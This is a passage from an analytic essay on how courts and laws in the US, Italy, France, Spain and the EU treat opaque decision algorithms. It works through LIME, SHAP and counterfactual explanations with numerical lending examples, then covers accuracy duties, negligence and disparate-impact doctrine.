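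The problem in Loomis was secrecy, since COMPAS is probably simple enough to understand if the company published it. The case therefore doesn't directly settle how a court would treat a published model that nobody could follow. The court's reasoning would help the government, though, because a defendant can check the inputs to a neural network as easily as the inputs to a points table. The court also approved the scores only as one factor among several. Coglianese and Lehr note that the court didn't mention this limit when it dealt with secrecy, so there is some doubt about how much the limit matters to that part of the ruling.

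### Teachers who couldn't check the result

Teachers in Houston had more success in court than Loomis. Their school district rated them with a vendor's algorithm and used poor scores as a basis for dismissal. The vendor refused to show its software to the teachers or even to the district. Nine teachers and their union sued, arguing that teachers couldn't verify their scores without access to the algorithm and the data.

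In 2017 a federal court refused to throw out the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair. Without the equations and code, the court said, the scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge". It accepted that it couldn't force the vendor to give up its trade secrets. But if that secrecy made the procedure unfair, the district would have to find another way to judge its teachers. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether it did.

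The same court rejected a separate claim that using the algorithm was irrational, even though outsiders couldn't replicate its results. This supports Coglianese and Lehr's view that the rationality test is easy to pass. The unfair-procedure claim was again about secrecy, and the opinion doesn't make clear whether the algorithm used machine learning. The teachers also wanted to verify their scores, which is different from understanding them. An expert with the code and data could rerun even a very complex model to check whether a teacher's score was calculated correctly. The court might therefore have accepted a model that nobody could explain, if its code and data had been published.

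Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, might not let a public authority rely on a model it cannot explain. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country. Some ended up far from home in posts they hadn't wanted, and the ministry couldn't clearly explain why. In April 2019 the court ruled in favour of a group of these teachers. It approved of automating routine decisions, but treated the algorithm as a legal rule written in mathematical form, which citizens must be able to know and judges must be able to review in full. The court held that being unable to understand how the ministry had allocated the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure.

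The court went further in December 2019, in other cases about the same reform. It held that people must be able to find out who made an algorithm, how it reaches decisions, what it prioritizes and what data it uses. A supplier to the state can't rely on commercial confidentiality to withhold this information. The authority must also explain the legal rule behind the technical formula in terms that citizens and judges can understand.

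The Italian algorithm matched teachers to posts using their rankings and preferences, a task for which people can write the rules. The ministry could have explained it, so the cases don't show that accuracy required opacity. But the requirement to translate the formula would be a serious obstacle for a complex model. A rule such as "higher-ranked teachers choose first" is easy to state, but a model that combines a thousand decision trees may have no short rule behind it. Publishing the code, which might have been enough in Houston, wouldn't meet the Italian standard.

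Spain's Supreme Court also ruled against secrecy in September 2025. It recognised the right of Civio, an open-government campaign group, to see the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for discounted electricity. The government had cited intellectual property and security as reasons to withhold the code. BOSCO applies conditions already set out in regulations, so it too was secret without being a complex predictor.

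### The French rule on self-revising algorithms

France comes closest to a legal bar on models that are too complex to explain. In 2018 its parliament passed a bill that let public authorities take more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The bill's challengers told the constitutional court that some algorithms revise their own rules as they learn, so an authority couldn't know which rules it had applied. The judges were reviewing the bill itself, so they had no particular model or applicant to consider.

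In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the bill's provision on algorithmic decisions because of the safeguards around it. An authority that lets an algorithm decide alone must say so in the decision, and must give the person affected the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If the authority can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The person can also ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority can't rely on the algorithm alone when it does so.

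These conditions deal mostly with secrecy and fair procedure, but the court's next condition addresses complexity. The authority must have enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. The court concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules can't be the sole basis for a decision without the authority's control and validation.

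The rule on self-revision still allows machine learning. A developer can fit a model to past cases and then freeze it, so that it applies the same calculation to everyone. An authority that refits the model every year, and has a competent person test and approve each new version, can argue that the model never revises its rules without validation. The rule would mainly affect systems that keep changing while in use.

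A frozen black box could still fail the duty to explain. Suppose a benefits office uses a frozen model made of 1,000 trees. The office knows which version it used and can reproduce every score, but it may not be able to tell a claimant, in detail and intelligibly, how the model treated their case. The court also described the provision as allowing algorithms to apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. A claimant could argue that nobody defined the rules inside those trees, because a computer found them in the data. The office could answer that it defined the rules when it tested and adopted the model. The decision doesn't settle which argument is right.

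The ban applies only when the algorithm decides alone, so it does not cover an official who uses a score as one piece of evidence and really makes the decision. The agency would still have some disclosure duties. According to the Défenseur des droits (2025), the French ombudsman, the rules on administrative algorithms apply whenever an agency uses one to make or help make a decision about an individual, whether or not the algorithm processes personal data.

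How much accuracy the benefits office would lose by replacing its 1,000 trees depends on the best model it can explain. If the trees have an AUC of 0.80 and an additive model has 0.79, the office can automate its decisions with the additive model and lose 0.01. If the best model it can explain reaches only 0.70, it has to accept much worse predictions or pay officials to make the decisions with the trees' score in front of them. To avoid both, the office would have to explain the trees in a way that claimants can understand and that accurately describes what the trees do.

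## Can an explanation added afterwards satisfy the law?

An explanation added afterwards can satisfy some legal duties if it describes the model accurately and covers what the duty requires. A bank or a benefits office could then comply with those duties while using an accurate black-box model. But two common methods of explaining a model can give different reasons for the same refusal, and even a true account of what the model did doesn't show that the refusal was right.

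The Reserve Bank of India requires lenders to give the main reasons in writing when they reject a loan application. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers what a bank could write if its model adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees. The bank could name the input that mattered most in an approximation of the model, describe a change that would have reversed the decision, or send a sentence that a loan officer wrote afterwards.

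### A simple formula for one applicant

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is a method that imitates the black box near one applicant with a short formula. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, describe the procedure. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the black box on each, and fits a formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the applicant. It chooses the formula g that minimises

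Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z stands for each altered copy in turn, π(z) is the weight on that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The formula is usually a weighted sum of the inputs, and its weights are the explanation.

Somebody has to choose π, and mathematics alone can't settle the choice. In the earlier lending example, the risk of default is 10 per cent when two yes/no answers match and 30 per cent when they differ. Take an applicant whose answers differ. Suppose LIME gives the applicant's own row a weight of 1, each row with one answer changed a weight of w, and the row with both changed a weight of w². Ignoring the penalty, each of the applicant's answers then adds 20(1 − w)/(1 + w) percentage points to the risk:

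| Weight w | Points added by each answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 10 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 20 |

For the same model and applicant, the lender could report that neither answer matters or that each adds almost 20 points. The last row correctly describes the effect of changing one answer, but its formula gives a risk of about −10 per cent if both change, when the correct figure is 30 per cent.

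### Dividing up the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost or gain among the players. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) illustrate them in *Justifiability and AI* with a $20 taxi ride. If Alice books first, the fare is $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob books first, the fare is $15 and Alice adds $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50.

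SHAP, the method behind the charts in Bell and colleagues' experiment, treats the inputs as players and the prediction as the fare. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other people. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

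For the applicant whose answers differ, v is 20 per cent with neither answer fixed, 20 with either one fixed, and 30 with both. Whichever answer is fixed first adds nothing and the second adds 10 points, so each answer gets 5 points when averaged over the two orders. Together they account for the whole difference between the applicant's risk and the average. Exact Shapley values always sum to this difference, but LIME's weights may not.

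The total is correct, but the explanation could mislead an applicant who wants to lower the risk. An applicant who reads that each answer added 5 points might change both, which would leave the risk at 30 per cent. Changing only one would cut it to 10 per cent.

The shares also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compares this applicant only with people whose answers match, the starting risk is 10 per cent and each answer's share rises to 10 points. Both calculations are right, but a notice that reports either figure without naming the comparison group could mislead.

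### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's record that would have reversed the decision. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* gives the example of a job applicant who would have got the job if they had known Spanish well. In the lending example, the lender could say that the risk would have been 10 per cent if the first answer had been different. The lender can check this by rerunning the model, so the statement can be exactly true. The EU's top court also suggested this kind of explanation in C-203/22.

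A firm can still choose which true statement to make. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a 25-year-old with an income of €25,000. The model would give a different result for someone aged 35 with €65,000, someone aged 60 with €80,000, or someone aged 70 with €25,000. The third case shows that age alone could reverse the decision. A lender that didn't want to disclose this could report the first case, which makes income look more important. An auditor who checked only whether the statement was true would find nothing wrong.

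Even an accurate counterfactual may not help an applicant get a loan. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a 55-year-old who would have got the loan at 50. The applicant can't become younger, but could use the information in a discrimination claim. Advice to cancel some credit cards is easier to follow, but doing so might change other inputs, such as the age of the oldest account. The lender might also refit its model before the applicant tries again.

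Counterfactuals have a drawback for the lender too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes them as the explanations closest to what a rejected applicant can use, but also the most useful to anyone who wants to game the model.

### Similar people, different explanations

Selbæk and Hammer note that different explanation methods routinely disagree about which inputs drove a prediction. A single method can also give very different explanations to two nearly identical people, even when the model makes the same prediction for both. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that where institutions have to reason consistently, such arbitrary variation is worse than no explanation, because it gives a false impression of transparency.

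Some sudden changes are unavoidable, though. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites a 2023 theorem by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven about explanations that give each input a score. The theorem shows that no such method can always point people towards a better result and also change only gradually from one person to the next.

A case with one input shows why. Suppose a lender approves loans of €5,000 or less, and also loans of €15,000 or more because it secures those on property. It refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most €5,000. Someone who asked for €6,000 should ask for less, so the amount needs a negative score, while someone who asked for €14,000 should ask for more, so it needs a positive one. If the score changes gradually between these two people, it must be zero for someone in the middle, which would wrongly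 suggest that the amount doesn't matter. If it jumps, two people who asked for almost the same amount get opposite advice.

The jump is correct here because people on either side of €10,000 need different advice. Instability alone therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is false. The lender could also avoid the problem by listing several counterfactuals, so that someone who asked for €10,000 would hear about both options.

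Dishonest firms are harder to deal with. LIME and many versions of SHAP run the model on altered records, some of which describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A firm could in principle build a model that detects such records and applies a non-discriminatory formula to them, but a discriminatory one to real applicants. The explanations would then describe the non-discriminatory formula. A regulator could guard against this by testing the model on real records.

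### How much of the model do explanations convey?

The best recent evidence in favour of these methods comes from Selbæk and Hammer, who tried to rebuild models from explanations of them. For each input, they drew a curve of its average effect according to the explanations. They then added the curves together to make predictions, fitting only the overall level. If the explanations describe how a model uses its inputs, the rebuilt version should behave like the original on new cases.

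Across 13 real datasets, the versions built from SHAP reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, and those built from LIME reproduced 54 per cent. When the researchers shuffled each curve, so that effects no longer matched the right values, both did worse than always predicting the average. The explanations therefore carried information about the models. LIME did worse than SHAP partly because its curves were too flat. After the researchers rescaled all the curves, LIME reached 76 per cent and SHAP 82.

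The SHAP versions also predicted real outcomes well. Their average AUC on the yes/no datasets was 0.895, close to that of the additive model in the same study and about 0.02 below the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer think this is some evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models. They argue that a firm can keep the black box's extra accuracy and still give explanations that convey nearly as much as an interpretable model would.

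But the black box still uses the information that the explanations leave out, and a particular applicant may have been refused because of it. In the lending example, the rebuilt model would give everyone a risk of 20 per cent. An additive model would too, but it wouldn't refuse anyone because of an interaction missing from its curves. The test also didn't involve human readers, and it measures average effects across many people, while a refused applicant wants an explanation of one decision.

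The study's results on measuring explanation quality may matter more to regulators. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures scored the originals higher. Their own measure and two others did so more than 95 per cent of the time. Two that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs did so only about a third of the time. The sixth usually scored originals above versions with random noise, but tended to score shuffled curves above the correct ones.

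*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well they could satisfy the AI Act. It translates the legal requirements into three properties: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Keeping these separate is sensible, because a firm can give a short explanation that is completely wrong.

### "Fool's gold"

Babic and Cohen call explanations from LIME and SHAP "fool's gold". They imagine a law school that chooses students by their college grades and admission test scores. On 150 invented applicants, a linear formula makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that closely matches the network for average applicants. For someone with a test score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires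 about 3.4. An applicant who relied on the line could reapply with 3.2 and be rejected again.

LIME would draw a new line near each applicant, which should reduce this error. Babic and Cohen object that two rejected applicants could then compare their explanations and find that each one's line would have admitted the other. They compare the method to a court clerk who notices that everyone a judge paroled one morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma. The clerk then tells a prisoner who was denied parole that lacking the diploma was the reason. This explanation fits the morning's decisions, but the judge may never have considered the diploma.

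If the objection applies to every explanation that varies from person to person, it rejects true explanations too. In the lending example, a yes to the first question raises one applicant's risk and lowers another's, so true explanations for the two have to differ. Unlike the clerk, a lender can also test an explanation by adding a diploma to the record, rerunning the model and seeing whether the decision changes. The comparison with the clerk is fair for a firm that doesn't run this test.

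Babic and Cohen want interpretable models to be the default, with black boxes allowed if there is evidence that they suit the task better. They oppose a general ban on black boxes because interpretable models may be less accurate on images or genetic data, and because a ban could hold back innovation. For organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept some loss of accuracy in return for knowing the real reasons for a decision. The comparisons on tabular data suggest that their default would usually reduce accuracy only slightly for that kind of data.

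### Clear rules that make no sense

An interpretable model can still produce baffling decisions. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish inscrutable models, which people can't follow, from nonintuitive ones, which people can follow without seeing why the rules make sense.

Babic and colleagues give a good example of the second kind, although they use it to make a point about trust. They imagine a system for allocating organs that is simple and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances for driving a red sports car. Everyone can understand the rule, and understanding it would make them trust the system less.

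If the same rule were hidden in a black box, Shapley values might reveal it, but they couldn't show why the car should matter, because they describe only the model, not the world. Selbst and Barocas therefore recommend examining how people built the model as well as the model itself. For the organ system, the developers' records might show who decided to include data on cars and whether anyone questioned that decision.

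American credit law mostly deals with inscrutability, because a lender has to name the true factor behind its decision but doesn't have to show why that factor predicts default. A nonintuitive model can therefore meet the requirement even where an inscrutable one might not.

### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates four things that people call explanations: which inputs influenced the result, why the standard is fair, how the person can correct or challenge the result, and who approved it. Providing one doesn't provide the others. LIME and Shapley values mainly help show which inputs influenced the result, while counterfactuals mainly help show that and how the person can correct or challenge it.

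An explanation can be true and still fail to justify the decision, as with the sports car. A justification can also sound reasonable without describing how the decision was made. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone because of their postcode, which stands in for ethnicity, but the bank cites their low income, a reason that would have been legitimate. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can conceal bias in this way.

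Babic and Cohen describe the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield as holding that a legitimate reason may be enough, even if it isn't what produced the result. A bank, for example, could give any acceptable reason that fits the facts. Babic and Cohen object that this could hide discrimination. They imagine a judge who cites a lack of remorse when giving Black defendants longer sentences but never raises it against white defendants. Each sentence looks acceptable alone, so the discrimination is visible only across cases. They accept that courts can't demand a judge's true motives, since people often don't know their own. But an interpretable model makes the real reasons available, so they see no excuse for accepting substitutes.

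Writing with Savulescu in 2026, the same two scholars gave justification a larger role. Babic and colleagues point out that appeal judges assess a trial judge's stated reasons without trying to uncover private motives, and that people trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. They conclude that people can trust a reliable black box if its decisions are justifiable. To justify a patient's place in a kidney queue, for example, a hospital would discuss the patient's need and chance of survival, and check whether the queue as a whole treated racial groups fairly. Babic and colleagues think people would have to do this reasoning, because a program probably can't settle which values should come first.

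They still favour interpretable models where these work, and still think LIME and SHAP fail to show how a model actually reached its output. But they now say that people affected by automated decisions need a right to justification more than a right to explanation. This view applies better to the kidney queue than to lending. A refused borrower who wants to know what to change needs the real reason for the refusal, as Babic and Cohen argued in 2023, and American law requires the lender to give it.

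Górski argues that borrowers should get both an explanation and a legal justification. He says that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a firm formally meets its transparency duties without giving people anything they can use. He therefore reads the right to an explanation in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive as including a legal justification. This is his proposed interpretation; the directive doesn't expressly mention justification.

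A lender could base a justification on Article 18(3) of the directive, which requires lenders to assess people using relevant, accurate and proportionate information about their finances. Suppose a lender says that frequent overdrafts lowered an applicant's score by 8 points. It could justify this by showing that overdrafts are relevant to whether someone can repay. But if the model had really relied on the make of the applicant's phone, the relevance of overdrafts would not justify the score. Checking whether a lender used permitted information requires a true account of what it used, so a justification can't replace the explanation.

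### Passing a legal test

No single method of explanation is likely to suit every area of law. Someone refused a loan needs a short reason, while a court deciding who should pay for harm caused by an AI system may need much more detail. Grozdanovski (2024) argues that fair liability disputes require post hoc explanations of how the system works and why it made the harmful decision. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) examined data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors and others who act on someone's behalf. It concluded that these fields need explanations with different properties, which current methods don't fully provide.

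Three of its authors, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, have since reviewed research that tries to connect law with explainable AI. They found that most of it fails, according to the blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026). The post also describes work by three researchers in Germany who conclude that the most popular methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

That is a serious limit, because according to the press release on C-203/22, an explanation must enable people to "understand and challenge" the decision. A Shapley value might show that two missed payments lowered an applicant's score, and the applicant could then prove that the bank had recorded them by mistake. But if the applicant really had missed the payments and the model gave them too much weight, the Shapley values would accurately show their effect on the score without showing that it was too large.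 To find that error, someone would have to compare the model's predictions with what happened to similar borrowers.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* goes further and says that post hoc methods can't support a real challenge, because they have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output. This is too strong, since exact Shapley values add up to the model's prediction and a firm can verify a counterfactual by testing it on the model. The same paper argues that data protection law offers weak guarantees because it doesn't require explanations to be faithful. It relies on a 2017 work for this, but C-203/22 has since required firms to explain what they actually did, which makes it harder to rely on an explanation that merely sounds right.

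In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also warned, in a 2022 circular since withdrawn, that post hoc methods only approximate the model. It said lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

A lender can at least check its reasons before it sends a notice. If the notice names a missed payment, the lender can remove that payment from the record and rerun the model. For the applicant whose two answers differ, it should change each answer alone, then both together. This would show that a notice listing both answers as problems, with 5 points each, is misleading. An accurate notice would state that the risk would have been 10 per cent if either answer alone had been different, but still 30 per cent if both had been.

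## When does the law itself demand accuracy?

Several areas of law require accuracy as well as reasons. A lender can fully explain a refusal and still have turned away someone who would have repaid. Data protection, credit, negligence and discrimination law can all penalise mistakes or the careless methods behind them, so the more accurate of two models is sometimes the more lawful one. But most of these duties set a minimum and don't require anyone to use the best model available.

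### Duties to be accurate

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This mainly concerns the facts that go into a model. A bank that wrongly records a missed payment breaks the rule, however good its model is. The rule is harder to apply to predictions. A 30 per cent risk of default isn't false just because the borrower repays, since seven in ten such borrowers are expected to repay. Recital 71, which is not binding, goes further and says that firms should use appropriate statistical procedures for profiling and minimise the risk of errors.

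Article 15 of the AI Act regulates the accuracy of the model itself. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their use, and the supplier must state that level in the instructions. Like the Act's transparency rules for suppliers, Article 15 applies to credit and recruitment systems from December 2027.

American credit law rewards lenders for testing their models. Under Regulation B, a scoring system is statistically sound if the lender built it from data on good and bad borrowers, validated it by accepted statistical methods, and rechecks it periodically to keep it predictive. Both a points table and a set of boosted trees can qualify. Lenders may use systems that don't meet this standard, but only a sound system may use an applicant's age directly as a predictor, and even then it can't count age against anyone aged 62 or over.

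American courts reviewing a public authority's procedure weigh both the risk of error and how much another safeguard would help, so they look at the whole procedure and not only the model. For example, a black box might get 800 of 10,000 benefit claims wrong, with no way for claimants to find the errors. A readable model might get 900 of the same claims wrong, but its explanations might help claimants get 150 of those decisions corrected. That would leave 750 wrong decisions, so the procedure with the readable model would be more accurate even though the model itself is less accurate.

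A duty to be accurate can also conflict with a duty to explain. Suppose a regulator requires a credit model to have an AUC of at least 0.75, and another law requires the lender to give the main reasons for its decisions. If the lender's best explainable model reaches 0.77, the lender can obey both. If that model reaches only 0.73, the lender has no lawful model and must find better data or leave the decisions to loan officers, whose accuracy may never have been measured. For any model below 0.75, greater accuracy brings the lender closer to compliance, contrary to the common claim that more accurate algorithms are less lawful.

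### Must a doctor use the better model?

Under negligence law, professionals must take as much care as their profession's standards require. In *Explainable AI under contract and tort law*, Hacker, Krestel and colleagues (2020) argue that this duty could require doctors to use some models and bar them from using others. They rely mainly on German and American law. They knew of no court that had ruled on whether a doctor must use such a model.

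They start with ordinary equipment. A hospital needn't buy every new X-ray machine that is more precise than its own, because the cost would be ruinous. But the minimum acceptable accuracy rises as better machines become available, and a hospital that never replaces its old one may eventually fall below it. For a predictive model to raise the minimum in this way, it would have to meet three conditions:

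1. It consistently does better than doctors working without it, both in independent studies and in real clinics, and using it isn't negligent in itself.
2. Doctors can fit it into their work, which usually means understanding its reasons well enough to disagree with it.
3. The practice can reasonably afford it. A small practice that can't should refer patients to one that has the model.

A doctor may therefore be allowed to use a black box without being obliged to. Using one is permissible if its extra accuracy outweighs the danger of errors that nobody can spot. Hacker and colleagues think a duty to use one could arise only in exceptional cases, for example if the model found more than 95 per cent of patients with a disease and the hospital had a panel of specialists to settle disagreements with it.

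When a doctor has to choose between a black box and an equally accurate explainable model, Hacker and colleagues say the doctor must choose the explainable one. If the black box is more accurate, the choice depends on whether doctors could recognise its mistakes from general medical knowledge alone. If they could, they should use the black box. If they would need to see the model's reasons, the standard of care favours the explainable model. Hacker and colleagues expect doctors to need the reasons more often than not.

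That expectation needs testing, because in the New York apartment experiment, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its biggest mistake. The result may not apply to doctors, who know far more about their patients than those participants knew about apartments, but a court shouldn't assume that a visible formula helps.

A doctor who uses a model must still exercise judgement, so always following the model is not the safest legal strategy. If there are good professional grounds for thinking the model is wrong, the doctor must overrule it, and isn't liable if it turns out to have been right. The doctor also isn't liable for following a proven model that was wrong, unless a professional should have seen the error.

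### Buying a company on a model's advice

Hacker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to managers deciding whether to buy another company. By some estimates, up to half of such deals fail within five years. In Germany and the United States, the business judgment rule protects managers from liability for most of these failures by giving them wide discretion as long as they gathered proper information first.

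A model that predicts failed mergers well could become part of that proper information. Its worst error would be to recommend a bad deal, because buying a company is expensive and shareholders are much less likely to complain about a good deal that never happened. Managers also need to be able to explain its advice, because other bodies within the companies must receive information about the merger and help decide on it. In 2020 few mergers involved machine learning, and nobody had established whether it reduced failures, so Hacker and colleagues treated a duty to use it as a matter for the future.

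They also tested, on a much simpler task, how much accuracy a professional might lose by choosing an explainable model. Seven models sorted 1,839 text messages into spam and ordinary messages. A deep neural network got 98.5 per cent right, a linear model 98.3, a naive Bayes model (which combines the evidence from individual words) 97.7 and a random forest 97.6. The deep network came first, and naive Bayes beat the forest by only about two messages, although the paper says that simple models outperformed more complex ones. The linear model made about four more mistakes than the deep network, so even a modest benefit from understanding the linear model could justify choosing it.

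### Can a simple rule be unfair because it is simple?

Discrimination law gives another reason to care about accuracy. Walter Zhang remarks that simple rules can discriminate more than complex ones, and *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves a corresponding theorem.

They imagine someone who ranks applicants and accepts them from the top. Each applicant's true merit depends on facts about them and not on their group. But one group is disadvantaged, so its share of applicants shrinks as merit rises. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells using only some of the facts, then scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average merit. Efficiency is the average merit of the people accepted, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

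According to the theorem, every such rule has an alternative that does at least as well on both efficiency and equity however many people the decision-maker accepts, and better on both for at least one number of acceptances.

In this example, a lender has 200 applicants, and group D is disadvantaged:

| Steady job | Savings | Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
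| Yes | Yes | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 70% | 30 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| No | No | 40% | 10 | 40 |

The lender can make 50 loans. Under its simple rule, it checks only whether applicants have a steady job, and picks 50 at random from the 100 who do. Under an improved rule, it first picks the ten people in group D who have both a job and savings, then picks 40 at random from everyone else with a job. Under a third rule, it checks for a job and savings but ignores the group, and lends to the 50 people who have both.

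| Rule | Average chance of repaying | Loans to group D |
|---|---|---|
| Job only | 80% | 15 |
| Job only, after group D applicants with a job and savings | 81% | About 19 |
| Job and savings | 90% | 10 |

The improved rule does better than the simple one on both measures, as the theorem guarantees. But the most accurate rule results in the fewest loans to group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same pattern in their own example, so the theorem doesn't show that more accurate rules are always fairer.

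It also doesn't show that the improved rule is legal. That rule ranks people in group D above people in group A who have the same job and savings. If the groups were races, American credit law would generally prohibit this. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that a group can also be defined by something decision-makers are often allowed to consider, such as living in a disadvantaged area.

The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The improved rule fits in one sentence and a loan officer could easily follow it, but it doesn't count as simple in the mathematical sense because one of its cells combines people in an irregular way. The theorem is about rules that ignore relevant facts. An additive model can use all the facts, so a lender could avoid the problem without using a black box.

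The paper's other main result, that simplifying a rule can create a motive to discriminate, may matter more to lawyers. Among the applicants with a steady job, members of group A have an 81 per cent chance of repaying on average and members of group D have 77 per cent. If the lender knows an applicant's savings, also knowing the group doesn't improve its prediction. But if it simplifies its rule by ignoring savings, the group becomes a useful predictor, and a lender interested only in profit has a reason to favour group A.

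Kleinberg and Mullainathan see something similar in laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. A large field experiment found that racial gaps in employers' responses to applicants grew after such laws took effect. Employers who couldn't ask about records may have relied more on race.

### A duty to look for a fairer model

American law can also treat a practice as discriminatory even if nobody intended it to be. Under disparate impact doctrine, someone can challenge a credit or hiring model because it disproportionately harms a protected group. The firm can defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the challenger can win by showing that an alternative would serve that need with less harm to the group.

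Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, think firms should have to look for a less discriminatory model themselves. They start from the fact that many models usually predict about equally well, which also makes it easier to find an intelligible one. Two credit models might each be wrong about 200 of 1,000 applicants, but not the same 200. If one approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants, while the other approves 57 and 47 per cent, the lender can hardly say it needs the model with the larger gap.

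A rejected applicant has neither the data nor the tools to find the better model. The lender has both, and already compares many versions to find the most accurate one. It could also compare each version's approval rates across groups with little extra work. Black and colleagues propose requiring a firm with a discriminatory model to prove that it made a reasonable search for a better one before using the model.

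One objection is that the search for a less discriminatory model might never end, because a slightly fairer one could always exist. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a firm stop when it can no longer expect another round of training to reduce the disparity by enough to be worthwhile. The search may also reduce the disparity only slightly. A model that makes few mistakes leaves little room to redistribute them, and a model that looks fairer on test data may not stay fairer on new applicants.

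The case of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, shows how hard it can be to agree on what "equally accurate" means. Upstart let its model be examined by an independent monitor, which found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried every combination of the model's inputs, along with different training settings, and found several models with smaller disparities.

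The monitor treated these models as good enough because their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's. Upstart said they would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The process ended in an impasse after almost two years. Upstart had also changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

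The monitor's test was reasonable, but a firm that tests its model on few borrowers will have a wide margin of uncertainty, so a clearly worse model could pass as equal. Courts and agencies haven't settled how well an alternative must perform. Some have required it to be equally effective, while others have accepted one that is comparably effective or costs the firm some revenue. If a model with an AUC of 0.77 is a fair substitute for one with 0.78, the duty to search affects many more lenders than if only an exact match counts.

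This duty doesn't necessarily lead to intelligible models. A lender might find one equally accurate model that is easier to understand and another that is less discriminatory, but none that is both, because each added requirement leaves fewer models to choose from.

Support from federal agencies has fallen sharply since Black and colleagues wrote. At the end of 2024, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* said federal and state regulators were instructing firms to search for fairer alternatives. By August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as had the CFPB and other agencies, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

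The CFPB has also weakened the rules themselves. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group sued the bureau for removing or narrowing three protections against discrimination in Regulation B, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the consumer law centre that helps represent them. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Job applicants have more secure protection, because Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991 and agencies can't repeal a statute.

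### A "lethal prejudice"?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended accurate black boxes in medicine by pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. London argued that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor can explain it, and called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is firm evidence of offsetting benefits to patients.

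Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate model doesn't automatically make patients healthier. A correct diagnosis helps only if the doctor believes it and acts on it sensibly. Experts often reject advice from an algorithm they have seen perform well, particularly if they find it opaque. Some users also need accuracy less than London assumes. In one study, some pathologists wanted a model only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good, and Hatherley and colleagues suggest that preferring the black box may be the lethal prejudice.

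Doctors' distrust is a practical reason to choose an interpretable model, but it may be temporary. If doctors rejected a black box that would save lives, a hospital could try to persuade them before settling for a worse model.

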